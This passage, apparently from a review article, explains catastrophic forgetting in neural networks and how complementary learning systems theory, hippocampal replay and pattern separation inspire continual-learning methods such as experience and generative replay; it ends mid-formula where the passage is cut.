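# Neuroscience-inspired continual learning, and whether brain-region analogies can explain what networks learn

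## Forgetting in neural networks, and the two things borrowed from the brain

Continual learning is learning from data that arrive in sequence, without access to all the earlier data at once. People do this throughout their lives. Someone who learns the violin, for example, does not forget how to play the piano. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots, do it badly. When a developer trains a network on something new, its performance on what it learned before usually collapses, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual workaround, retraining from scratch, is expensive. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), companies tend to do this at intervals, using all the old and new data.

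Researchers in neuroscience-inspired continual learning look to the brain for a better remedy for forgetting. They mostly copy two of its features. One brain structure records single experiences quickly while another learns general knowledge slowly, and different regions specialise in different kinds of work. Some researchers also hope that if part of a network imitates a known brain region, what neuroscientists have found out about that region might explain what that part of the network does.

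### Why new training overwrites old

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on a signal of its own. To train the network, a program shows it an example, measures the error in its answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Every answer comes from the same set of weights, so each fact depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many facts. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French (1999) argued that this sharing lets networks generalise to new inputs and cope with degraded ones, but also means that new learning can damage old learning.

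A little algebra shows where the damage comes from. Suppose a network has finished learning task A, and its weights sit at a point where the error on A is as low as it will go. Training on task B then moves the weights by some amount Δ. At the bottom of a valley the ground is level, so for small moves the error on A rises by roughly

½ Δᵀ H Δ

where H is a matrix that records how sharply the error on A curves upwards in each direction. Moves along flat directions cost task A almost nothing, and moves along sharply curved ones cost a great deal. Ordinary training on B ignores H and follows the error on B alone. As Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, point out, nothing guarantees that weights which solve B will also solve A. Larger moves can be worse than the formula suggests: French describes "weight cliffs", places where even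 a short step radically disrupts earlier learning.

Early researchers knew that some interference would occur, but some expected it to be mild. Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this with school arithmetic. They taught a small network the 17 "ones" sums (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got all of them right, and then taught it only the 17 "twos" sums. By French's account, the score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within the first five learning trials on the twos and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth trial the network got none of the ones sums right. Even its performance on 2+1 and 1+2, which belonged to both sets, declined at first. People forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers slowly lost the pairs they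 had learned between nonsense syllables and adjectives ("dax" with "regal") as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

The collapse comes from the order of the training data, not from a lack of capacity. Van de Ven and colleagues note that the same network learns both tasks when their examples are mixed together.

Modern networks still have this problem. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the 1989 one on a small transformer, the type of network that underlies today's language models. They taught it to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them, and finally add modulo 1,000. With plain training, the model lost its accuracy on earlier tasks as it learned each new one. They then repeated the sequence, but before each new task they froze a copy of the model, used the copy to generate examples of the old tasks,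 and trained the original model on these along with the new material. This eliminated the forgetting. The method is a form of replay, which means reactivating or regenerating earlier experiences so that a network can learn them again together with new ones.

### Stability against plasticity

A network whose weights never changed would forget nothing, but it would also learn nothing. Researchers call the tension between retaining old knowledge (stability) and learning new things (plasticity) the stability-plasticity trade-off, and average accuracy can hide it. A network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as a network that scores 100% and 0%, although the first forgot everything and the second learned nothing. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists separate measures. Its measure of forgetting subtracts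 the network's current accuracy on each old task from its best past accuracy on that task, then averages over the old tasks. By that measure, McCloskey and Cohen's network showed the maximum possible forgetting.

Researchers disagree about how fundamental the trade-off is. Marek and colleagues argue that it applies only when nothing in the training objective refers to the old data or when the network is nearly full. When they trained a very small model on so much text that it neared its storage limit, it could not improve its Spanish without losing English, whereas a model of the same kind with spare capacity could. If they are right, the trade-off is partly a result of how people train networks and how large they make them, rather than a law of learning, and a brain-inspired design has to be compared with an ordinary network that has spare capacity and some replay.

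### Three test settings

Whether a method "prevents forgetting" also depends on what the network has to do in the test. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) sorted the tests into three settings and tested a range of methods in each. In one benchmark, Split MNIST, the network learns to classify images of the ten handwritten digits, two digits at a time (for example, 0 and 1, then 2 and 3). The table gives the final accuracy of a network with no protection against forgetting and of one trained on all the digits together.

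| Setting | Question about an image of a 1 | Pairs in sequence | All digits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | "This comes from the first pair. Is it a 0 or a 1?" | 84% | 100% |
| Domain-incremental | "Is it even or odd?" (pair not given) | 60% | 99% |
| Class-incremental | "Which of the ten digits is it?" | 20% | 98% |

The class-incremental setting is the hardest because the network must tell apart digits it never saw together in training. Suppose it learns to tell 0 from 1, then learns to tell 2 from 3 without losing the first skill. It still hasn't learned to tell 1 from 2, which it must do to classify a 1 correctly. The 20% in the table is about what a network would score if it recognised the last pair of digits and got all the others wrong.

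A method's results in one setting are therefore a poor guide to its results in another. One well-known method, which discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, scored 99% in the task-incremental setting and 21% in the class-incremental one. The task-incremental setting also has a trivial solution, which is to keep a separate small network for each task so that learning one task can't overwrite another. Most of the methods van de Ven and colleagues tested did worse than this.

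### The brain regions that recur

Four names come up again and again in this research.

The theory of complementary learning systems (CLS) holds that the brain needs both a fast and a slow learner. In this theory, the fast learner is the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe. According to *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (Jun, Marupudi and colleagues, 2025), the hippocampus stores detailed memories of single experiences, gives similar experiences distinct codes so that they interfere less (pattern separation), and replays them over time.

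According to CLS, the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, learns slowly and draws general knowledge from many experiences. Consolidation is the transfer of memories from the fast store into the neocortex's slowly changing connections.

The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the neocortex, and modellers use it as inspiration for control mechanisms. Flesch and colleagues review evidence that its signals keep an animal on task by biasing activity in sensory and motor regions. Some of its cells respond to the current rule, and patients with damage there tend to pick the wrong task.

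The thalamus is a paired cluster of cells near the centre of the brain. Most sensory signals pass through it on their way to the neocortex, as do some signals between regions of the neocortex. Modellers therefore tend to use it as an analogy for routing or for gating (switching parts of a network on or off according to the task).

Catastrophic forgetting can also occur in the brain. French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second wait no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as if they had forgotten the original lesson. Rats that had learned both intervals during the same period switched between them quickly. Rats have both a hippocampus and a neocortex, so having both evidently doesn't guarantee protection against catastrophic forgetting.

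### Two hopes

Engineers hope that principles taken from the brain will reduce forgetting in networks. Kudithipudi and colleagues (2022) identify what lifelong learning requires and the biological mechanisms believed to provide it, then review machine-learning models that implement something analogous. Other methods for reducing forgetting have no direct biological inspiration. The same article sets aside a body of these, and researchers keep developing new ones. In a recent example, *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) found that forgetting in language models concentrates in the output weights for tokens (words or pieces of words) that seldom occur in the new training text. A small adjustment to the training procedure removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in the seven of eight test configurations that trained stably.

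Some researchers hope that people can understand a part of a network through the brain region it resembles. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) divided the layers of a language model into four modules, each aligned with a known network of the human brain. They concluded that this specialisation makes models "both more human-like and more human-interpretable".

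Researchers often hope that borrowing from the brain will both reduce forgetting and make networks easier to interpret. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) credits brain-like modules with both benefits, but its examples come from different systems. It cites modular networks that kept old skills better as examples of reduced forgetting, and networks assembled from separate functional components as examples of interpretability. Success at one would not establish the other, because a network can retain its old skills and still be hard to interpret, or forget its first task while learning a second even if its parts are easy to understand.

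A representation is the pattern of internal activity with which a network encodes an input. It can outlast the behaviour that depended on it, so a drop in test scores does not prove that the representation is gone. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then continued training them on text with half of the rules removed. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules. But when a deleted rule appeared in the input, the internal activity stayed almost the same as for an equivalent rule that had been kept, and the models could still use the deleted rule to predict what came next. This internal knowledge decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

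Ablation means disabling chosen units or modules to see which abilities decline. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that removing one of their modules substantially lowers performance on tests that need its speciality. This shows that the module matters for those tests, but not what it encodes. It is evidence of specialisation only if other abilities decline much less.

Interpretability is the extent to which people can make correct, testable claims about what a network's parts encode and do. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) defines it more loosely, as the extent to which people can examine and understand a model's inner workings. The stricter definition matters here because a familiar label such as "hippocampus" can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the label is accurate.

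### How strong is the analogy?

When researchers call part of a network "hippocampal", they may be making any of three claims, and each calls for its own test.

The weakest of these treats the brain as a source of ideas. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, gives the example of convolutional networks, which process images and are modelled on the stages of the visual system. The engineering test is to build the network with and without the borrowed feature, give both versions the same memory and computing budget, and see which forgets less in the same setting. The method would work just as well if the biology turned out to be wrong. Success on this test would therefore be enough to justify the engineering hope, but would give no support to the explanatory one.

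A stronger claim is that the part does the same job as the brain region it is named after. Jun and colleagues make this claim for their model, which copies what the hippocampus and neocortex do rather than how they are built, though they concede that the match is "not a 1:1 mapping". To support such a claim, researchers would have to name the job in advance, measure it in the part that carries the label, find less of it elsewhere, and show that ablating the part damages that job in particular. Naming the job is hard because a label like "hippocampus-like" doesn't tell a reader which job to expect, and different models assign the same job to different regions. Pattern completion, the recovery of a whole memory from a fragment, belongs to the neocortex in Jun and colleagues' model. In *HiCL* (2025), another brain-inspired learner, it belongs to a layer named after CA3, a subregion of the hippocampus.

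The strongest claim is that part of a network shares a mechanism or code with the brain, meaning that it does the job through the same steps or with similarly arranged patterns of activity. The stages of *HiCL* match those of the hippocampal circuit by design, so the claim still needs a comparison with measurements from brains. It also needs a rival model that performs equally well by other means, because otherwise a match might only reflect the demands of the task.

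Flesch and colleagues describe a study that compared two rival accounts of how the brain represents a pair of tasks. Volunteers decided whether to plant pictured trees, judging by leafiness in one garden and by branchiness in the other. The researchers trained networks on a simplified version of the task, varying only the strength of the initial weights. Networks with strong initial weights kept both features in their internal code, in a grid that mirrored the input. Those with weak initial weights compressed whichever feature was irrelevant and placed the two tasks on separate planes at right angles to each other. Both kinds learned the task, so the researchers could not tell from test scores which was more like a brain. They found the right-angled arrangement in scans of the volunteers' parietal and prefrontal cortex. That is good evidence against the grid as an account of those regions,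 though a scan averages over many cells, and other mechanisms might produce the same geometry.

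## The argument that a learner needs a fast and a slow memory

The theory of complementary learning systems began as an explanation of amnesia in which damage to the hippocampus wipes out recent memories but spares old ones. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) based their explanation on forgetting in artificial networks. They argued that a network must change its weights slowly to extract general knowledge from experience, so it needs a separate place to store recent events.

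### Recent memories go, remote ones stay

In 1957 the surgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described a patient, HM, who had lost much of the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue on both sides of the brain in an operation for epilepsy. His memory was severely impaired for anything that happened afterwards, and for the weeks and months before. His intellect was intact, and his older memories seemed to be too. People with this kind of damage still learn some things normally if the learning is gradual, as when they practise tracing a figure seen in a mirror over several sessions. But they have great trouble learning arbitrary pairings, such as two unrelated words, that other people learn in a few exposures.

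In some severe cases, the loss of earlier memories reaches back 15 years or more, with older memories less affected. Animal experiments give clearer evidence because the experimenter decides when the learning and the damage happen. Kim and Fanselow (1992) placed rats in an unfamiliar box and paired a tone with a shock 15 times. They destroyed the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later, then put the rats back in the box to see whether they froze in fear. Rats that had the operation after one day showed hardly any fear of the box. The longer the delay before the operation, the more fear the rats showed.

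The rats without a hippocampus remembered better after a month than after a day, so something must have built up outside the hippocampus while it was still working. Suppose instead that the brain made a strong copy of the memory in the hippocampus and a weak one in the neocortex at the start, and both then decayed. These rats would have had only the weak copy, and they would have remembered less after a month than after a day.

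The evidence from monkeys supports the same conclusion but is noisier. Zola-Morgan and Squire (1990) taught monkeys which object to choose in each of 100 pairs of junk objects. After surgery to remove the hippocampus and nearby cortex, the monkeys chose correctly a little over 60% of the time on pairs learned about a week before surgery and about 70% of the time on pairs learned 11 weeks before. Guessing would give 50%.

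### A network learns about penguins

McClelland and colleagues asked why the brain doesn't write lasting memories directly into the neocortex, since they end up there anyway, and why the transfer takes weeks or years. They looked for answers in a small network designed by David Rumelhart. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", the network had to activate the right completions, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". Eight units in the middle held its internal code for each concept.

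The researchers trained the network on a mix of facts about two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish, changing the weights slightly after each fact. After 25 passes through the facts, the codes were essentially random, and the one for "oak" was closer to "canary" than to "pine". After 200 passes, the plants had separated from the animals. After 500, the two members of each pair had similar codes. The codes for "oak" and "pine" converged because the right answers about them were similar, since nothing in the input marked the two as alike.

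Similar codes let knowledge spread from one concept to another. When the network learned that a sparrow is a bird, with this fact mixed among the others, it gave "sparrow" a code close to those of "robin" and "canary". It then appropriately answered questions about sparrows that had never come up in training.

McClelland and colleagues then taught the network about penguins, an awkward case because they are birds that swim and can't fly. They did this in two ways, each starting from the network after its 500 passes and using the same learning rate. In focused training, they presented only the penguin facts, up to 100 times. In interleaved training, they added the penguin facts to the full set and continued as before. During both, they measured the average error on the 15 older facts about what things can do.

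Focused training taught the network the penguin facts much faster than interleaved training did, but the network came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers improved slightly for fish, which do swim, and got much worse for other birds. With interleaved training, it learned about penguins slowly and lost little of its older knowledge. The paper plots these results as curves, without percentages. For comparison, it describes another of McCloskey and Cohen's simulations, in which a network learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same first words with new partners. That network lost virtually all of the first list before it got anything on the second right. McClelland and colleagues judge the damage from focused penguin training not quite as catastrophic, though far greater than with interleaving.

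From this they concluded that the brain doesn't write new memories straight into the neocortex because rapid changes there would damage what it already holds. In their account, the transfer to the neocortex is slow because each new memory has to mix with the old ones.

### Why accurate learning is slow

The statistical side of the argument is easiest to see in a running average. After each observation, the learner moves its estimate a fraction e of the way towards the new value:

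new estimate = old estimate + e × (observation − old estimate)

Suppose the observations vary independently around a fixed mean, with variance σ². After many steps the variance V of the estimate settles down, so that each update leaves it unchanged:

V = (1 − e)² V + e² σ², and therefore V = σ² × e / (2 − e)

At e = 0.5, the estimate's error variance is 0.33 times the variance of the data, about the same as for an ordinary average of the last three observations. At e = 0.05, it is 0.026 times the variance of the data, equivalent to an average of 39 observations. McClelland and colleagues make the same point with a learning rule that sets the connection weight between two units to a running average of the product of their activities, so the calculation also applies to it.

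A slow average is a poor record of a single event. At e = 0.05, one observation makes up only 5% of the new estimate. Raising the rate helps only briefly. At e = 0.5, the observation initially makes up 50% of the estimate, but each later observation halves that share. After four more, the fast average retains less of the original event (3.1%) than the slow one does (4.1%). No choice of e gives a learner both an accurate picture of the world and a durable record of a single event, so it has to store the event separately.

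Another reason for networks with several layers to learn slowly is that the best change to one weight depends on the values of the others. If all the weights change a lot at once, some changes undo others and the weights can swing back and forth. With small steps, the training algorithm can recompute the right direction before the weights have moved far.

The learning rate need not stay the same for life. The best way to estimate a fixed mean is to take large steps at first and smaller ones later, moving the estimate 1/n of the way toward the nth observation. McClelland and colleagues suggest that the neocortex may likewise learn quickly in early childhood and then slow down. They suggest this could partly explain why adults remember so little of infancy: the cortical codes have changed so much that the old hippocampal records no longer match them.

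### Where the damage comes from, and two cures

The interference appears even in a unit with three inputs. Suppose its weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0). For input A = (1, 1, 0), the unit outputs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct. For a new input, B = (0, 1, 1), it outputs 0.5, but the correct output is 0. One full correction subtracts 0.25 from each of B's two active weights, which leaves (0.5, 0.25, −0.25). The unit now outputs 0 for B, but its output for A has fallen to 0.75.

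The correction to B's answer was −0.5, and half of it fell on A because A shares half of B's active inputs. In general:

change in A's answer = correction to B's answer × (A · B) / (B · B)

When inputs are either 0 or 1, A · B is the number of active inputs that A and B share, and B · B is the number of active inputs in B. A loses more as the overlap grows.

Pattern separation prevents this by removing the overlap. Suppose the unit receives its input from two detectors, one that fires only when the first and second inputs are on together, and one that fires only when the second and third are. A becomes (1, 0) and B becomes (0, 1). They have no active detector in common, so correcting the answer to B can't change the answer to A.

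This remedy also removes the network's ability to generalise. With the original code, a unit that had learned only about A already gave half of A's answer for B, because A and B share input. That answer happened to be wrong for B, but the same kind of spread produced the right answers about sparrows. McClelland and colleagues therefore rejected simply giving the whole network codes that overlap less, which several researchers had proposed by 1995 to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

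Interleaving keeps the overlap and alternates the corrections, starting with A again, then B, then A, and so on. After each correction to B, the unit's answer to A is 0.75, then 0.94, then 0.98. The weights approach (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), which gives the right answer to both. This solution was available all along, but training on B alone didn't reach it. Interleaving works only if A keeps appearing in training.

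As evidence from real brains, McClelland and colleagues cite a personal communication from the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich. He found that highly repetitive movement tasks blurred the distinct responses of cells in sensory cortex and led to a loss of coordination, which varied practice could correct. But people don't always learn best from interleaved practice. According to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, they do better with it when a task has no simple rule, and better with one topic at a time when there is a rule. The rule-based cases suggest that people have ways of learning that the penguin network lacks.

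### How the hippocampus keeps memories apart

The anatomy of the hippocampus suggests how it might separate patterns. Signals from much of the neocortex converge on the entorhinal cortex, which passes a compressed version of them to three parts of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need*, describe what each part is thought to do.

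The dentate gyrus separates similar input patterns, so that they share fewer active cells. In rodents, about 200,000 entorhinal cells feed about a million cells in the dentate gyrus, where strong inhibition keeps nearly all of them silent. A cell there fires only when several of its inputs are active together, like the detectors in the worked example. In an illustration by Kumaran and colleagues, two input patterns share 60% of their active units, and the patterns they produce across ten such detectors share 33%.

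Between 0.5% and 1% of cells in the dentate gyrus are active at a time, compared with 7–10% in the entorhinal cortex. For two unrelated patterns, the share of one pattern's active cells that are also active in the other equals the fraction of cells active overall. By the formula above, correcting one memory would disturb an unrelated one by about 1% of the correction in the dentate gyrus and 7–10% in the entorhinal cortex, compared with 50% in the three-input example.

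CA3 stores the memory. Each active dentate cell has powerful connections to about 15 cells in CA3, and together these connections select the group of CA3 cells that represents the experience. The connections among the cells in that group then strengthen, so that if some of them are active later, they reactivate the rest. This is called pattern completion, and it is how seeing the watering hole brings back the memory of the lion. CA3 also seems to do some separating. When a new input closely resembles a stored one, CA3's activity moves towards the stored pattern, but when the resemblance is weak, CA3 forms a new pattern.

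CA1 can translate a completed CA3 pattern back into the original activity in the neocortex through its connections with the entorhinal cortex. These connections change slowly, which keeps the translation stable.

Experiments support the division of labour, at least for the dentate gyrus. In one study that Kumaran and colleagues review, a small change to an animal's surroundings strongly altered activity in the dentate gyrus but hardly changed its input from the entorhinal cortex. In another, damage to the dentate gyrus made it harder for animals to learn different responses to two very similar places, but had little effect when the places were less alike.

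### Replay

A memory stored in the hippocampus can reach the neocortex only if it is reactivated. McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus trains the neocortex by reactivating stored memories during rest and sleep, with each reactivation slightly changing the neocortical connections.

They had some direct evidence. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 cells at a time in the CA1 region of rats. Cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it later slept in a different place. The pattern was absent in sleep before the exploration. But in 1995 there was little direct evidence that such activity reached the neocortex.

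Kumaran and colleagues described further evidence in 2016. Place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot, fire again in the same sequence during rest, about 20 times faster than in the original experience. This replay happens during sharp-wave ripples, which are brief synchronised bursts of activity in the hippocampus, and researchers have recorded coordinated replay in the visual cortex. Disrupting the ripples significantly impaired consolidation in rats. Blocking the output of the hippocampal region CA3 in mice after they had learned to fear a place reduced the ripples and impaired consolidation.

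The disruption experiments are good evidence that ripples help new memories last. They don't test the theory's other claim, that mixing new memories with old ones protects the old ones. Researchers would still need to show that an animal deprived of replay loses earlier knowledge when it learns something new.

It is also unclear where the old material in the mix comes from. Kumaran and colleagues list several possibilities. The hippocampus might replay other recent memories, or only those related to the new one. Or the neocortex might produce activity that fits what it already knows, with no faithful record of any past event. This last option resembles Marek and colleagues' frozen model, which generated its own examples of old tasks.

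McClelland and colleagues never simulated the hippocampus itself. They treated it as a black box that supplied memories to a model of the neocortex, and summed up the transfer in two equations. The strength of the hippocampal trace, S_h, decays at a rate D_h:

S_h(t) = S_h(0) × exp(−D_h t)

The neocortical trace, S_c, grows through replay and decays slowly at a rate D_c. Its change at each time step is:

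ΔS_c = C × S_h × (1 − S_c) − D_c × S_c

C combines how often replay happens with how much the neocortex learns each time. With the values fitted to Kim and Fanselow's rats, the hippocampal trace falls from 0.8 to about 0.2 over 28 days, while the neocortical one rises from 0.03 to about 0.34. The fitted decay rates imply that a hippocampal trace loses half its strength in under three days in rats that had learned a food preference from another rat, but in almost two years in people recalling television shows. The equations fit the data well in the fear and object-choice experiments, but that isn't a demanding test, because they have five adjustable numbers for each experiment and the animal studies provide only eight or ten averages to match.

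### A faster neocortex and a hippocampus that generalises

Kumaran and colleagues revised the theory in three ways, and each blurs the original contrast between the two systems.

Rats replay routes to rewards more than other routes, and sometimes replay shortcuts they have never taken, so replay does more than copy experience. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the hippocampus replays important events more often, which gives them more weight in the neocortex than their frequency alone would. Their example is a child who knows many friendly dogs and meets one frightening one. In the running average with e = 0.05, one such encounter makes up 5% of the estimate, but ten replays in a row raise its share to 40%. They suggest that in post-traumatic stress disorder, repeated reactivation may turn a single terrible event into a dominant memory.

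The hippocampus also contributes to generalisation, which the 1995 theory left to the neocortex. In one type of experiment, people see object A paired with B, and B paired with C, and then have to infer that A and C are connected. The hippocampus helps with this even within a single session, too soon for slow consolidation to explain it. One account is that it stores the two pairs in a combined code. In Kumaran and McClelland's model, REMERGE, it keeps separate records of the pairs, and its output is fed back in as a new input. Seeing A activates the record of AB, the B in that record activates the record of BC, and this activates C. Researchers can't yet tell from the evidence which account is right, and both may be right in different circumstances.

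The finding that was hardest to reconcile with the theory was that the neocortex can learn fast. Tse and colleagues (2007) spent several weeks teaching rats to find food in an arena where each of six flavours signalled a different location. The rats then learned two new pairs of flavour and place after a single exposure to each, and still remembered them after the researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats trained in one arena could not learn new pairs this way in an unfamiliar one. The theory held that consolidation was slow, but it took no more than two days when the new pairs fitted a framework the rats already had.

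McClelland returned to the 1995 network to test whether it could do the same. He had originally taught it about penguins, which contradict what it knew about birds. When he instead taught it about a new bird that flies, it learned quickly without damaging older knowledge. The three-input unit shows why older knowledge survives. If the right answer for B had been 0.5, the unit would already have given it, and its answer for A would not have changed. Learning is fast because the network's layers already contain a suitable internal code, so the network only needs to connect the new item to it. Kumaran and colleagues therefore revised the theory to say that the rate of neocortical learning depends on prior knowledge, and they no longer describe it as inherently slow.

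This makes the theory fit the brain better but its labels less informative. In 1995, calling a component "hippocampal" implied that it learned fast and kept experiences apart, while "neocortical" implied that it learned slowly and generalised. After 2016, a component that generalises could have either label.

### When more consolidation does harm

The 1995 argument rests on the assumption that replaying memories into the neocortex improves its general knowledge. *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (Sun, Advani and colleagues, 2023) showed that replay can make that knowledge worse. Its model has three simple networks. The "teacher" stands for the environment and produces examples, each a mixture of a real regularity and random noise. The "notebook" stands for the hippocampus and stores the examples after one exposure. The "student" stands for the neocortex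 and learns gradually as the notebook replays the examples.

The student had 100 inputs and the notebook held 100 examples. Sun and colleagues continued replay and measured the student's error on examples it had never seen. When the teacher produced no noise, this error kept falling. When the regularity was four times as strong as the noise, the error fell and then rose. When the regularity was only a twentieth as strong as the noise, replay only increased the error. With enough replay, the student always reproduced the stored examples, including any noise, which statisticians call overfitting.

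A low learning rate reduces the running average's error because every observation is new. But replaying the same 100 memories adds no new information, so a slow learner eventually fits the peculiarities of those 100.

Sun and colleagues therefore propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this helps generalisation. The predictable parts move to the neocortex, and the rest stays in the hippocampus, where the animal can still recall it. The 1995 theory also predicted that idiosyncratic details would consolidate poorly, but because the hippocampal trace might fade before the neocortex had learned them, in which case they would be lost. McClelland, who was not involved in the 2023 work, told Quanta Magazine that it "addresses aspects of generalization" his group had not considered (*The Usefulness of a Memory Guides Where the Brain Saves It*, 2023).

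To stop at the right moment, the brain would need some way to judge how predictable its experiences are. Sun and colleagues show that this is possible in principle. In their model, a supervisor can hold back 10–20% of the stored examples, test the student on them and end the replay when the student's error starts to rise. This is easy to do in machine learning, but no one knows whether the brain does anything like it. The model's student is also a single-layer linear network, which is far simpler than a neocortex.

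### Do old memories ever leave the hippocampus?

*Competitive Trace Theory* describes the standard theory of consolidation, in which the hippocampus trains the neocortex until the connections there are strong enough to support recall without the hippocampus. Complementary learning systems (CLS) theory grew out of the same evidence and offered a reason why this process is slow.

Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed a competing account, multiple trace theory, in 1997. As *The medial temporal lobe* summarises it, the theory holds that the hippocampus is involved in recalling every episode a person remembers, however old. Each time someone recalls an event, the hippocampus stores another trace of it. These traces contain the setting and spatial detail, while the neocortex stores mostly facts without context.

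On this view, old memories survive hippocampal damage because they have turned into general knowledge. A patient may know that a wedding took place and who was there without being able to relive any of it. *The Hippocampus Remains Activated over the Long Term* traces this interpretation to the psychologist Laird Cermak and supports it with brain imaging showing that the hippocampus stayed active when people retrieved old memories that were still episodic.

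Imaging can show that a region is active during recall, but not that recall would fail without it. Studies of brain damage test this, but their results conflict. Kumaran and colleagues accept that some evidence suggests the hippocampus and surrounding regions are needed for as long as a person retains the details of an event. But *Remote Memory in Epilepsy* notes that damage to parts of the temporal neocortex can itself erase memories of remote events, so the neocortex must hold something those memories depend on. Tests of fear in rats can't settle the matter alone, because a rat that freezes in a box may be recalling an episode or may only have learned that the box is dangerous.

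Recent reviews tend to give the hippocampus a longer role in memory than the standard theory does. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* (2026) describes consolidation as selective and reports that recalling a memory can activate the hippocampus even when the memory is based mainly in the neocortex. *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* (2026) sets out a third account, alongside the two rival ones, in which cells in the hippocampus and neocortex keep working together.

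The positions may be closer than they look. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* describes a model in which memories pass to connections that learn more slowly and retain more, but limits on the transfer can leave some memories dependent on the hippocampus for life. The neocortex needs protection from rapid change whether or not every memory transfers, so the case for two systems doesn't depend on complete transfer. Whether transfer is complete matters more for the size of the fast store. A machine built this way can clear its fast memory and reuse the space if everything worth keeping eventually moves out. If some details stay there permanently, the store has to grow with experience or the machine has to discard some of them.

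## Image classifiers built with a fast and a slow memory

Engineers who implement complementary learning systems (CLS) theory have to decide what the fast store holds and how the slow learner learns from it. The simplest fast store is a list of old training examples. Some engineers replaced the list with a network that generates examples, and others added a second copy of the classifier's weights that changes slowly. Most tested their systems on image classification. Researchers still start from the theory's division between a fast and a slow memory, as *Episodic looking* (2026) does.

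### A buffer of old examples

In experience replay, the program keeps a small buffer of past images and their labels. At each training step, it takes a batch of new images and a random batch from the buffer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on both. Because the error includes examples from old tasks, weight changes that worsen performance on those examples are penalized.

The program usually can't know how many examples are coming, so it needs a rule for what to keep. One common rule is reservoir sampling. The first M examples fill the buffer's M places. After that, the nth example enters with probability M/n and overwrites a place chosen at random. An example already in the buffer therefore survives that step with probability

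1 − (M/n) × (1/M) = (n − 1)/n

Each earlier example is in the buffer of size M with probability M/(n − 1) before the nth example arrives, and with probability M/n afterwards. Every example seen so far has the same chance of being in the buffer.

Replaying images from a small buffer helps a lot. In *Learning Fast, Learning Slow*, Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2022) compared methods on Split CIFAR-10, in which a network learns to classify ten kinds of small photographs, two kinds at a time. In the class-incremental setting, where the network must choose among all ten, a network with no protection against forgetting scored 19.6%. Replay from a buffer of 200 images, about 20 of each kind, raised this to 44.8%, and a buffer of 5,120 images raised it to 82.5%. A network trained on all ten kinds at once scored 92.2%.

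*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) also found a very large gain from tiny buffers, with little extra computation, and recommended plain replay as a baseline for all new methods. The networks in that study memorised their buffers completely, yet this helped them on images they had not seen. Training on new tasks as they arrived kept the networks from fitting only the buffer, so they avoided the overfitting that Sun and colleagues found with too much replay of a fixed set of memories.

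Plain replay also improves with techniques that don't come from neuroscience. *A simple but strong baseline for online continual learning* (2022) trained on each buffered batch several times and randomly altered the images. Neither change consistently improved results alone, but together they improved plain replay and three of its variants.

Kemker and Kanan (2017), in *FearNet*, trace rehearsal, the practice of mixing old examples into new training, to a 1989 paper, published six years before the complementary learning systems (CLS) theory that now justifies it. The theory explains why rehearsal works and suggests a biological counterpart. But not all of a CLS-inspired system's gain over an unprotected network can be credited to the theory, because a plain buffer of old examples already provides much of it.

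### Inventing the old examples

Developers sometimes can't keep old data, for privacy or storage reasons. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) replaced the buffer with a generator, a network that produces images like those it learned from. They argued that a generator was also closer to biology than a buffer. Experimenters had created a false memory by stimulating memory traces in the hippocampus, which suggested to Shin and colleagues that the hippocampus does more than replay stored experiences.

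When a new task arrives, the old generator produces images of the earlier tasks and the old classifier labels them. A new classifier learns from these and from the real new images together. A new generator learns from the same mixture, so that it can stand in for all the tasks next time. The classifier's training minimises the average of

L(θ) = r × ℓ(S(x; θ), y) + (1 − r) × ℓ(S(x′; θ), S(x′; θ_old))

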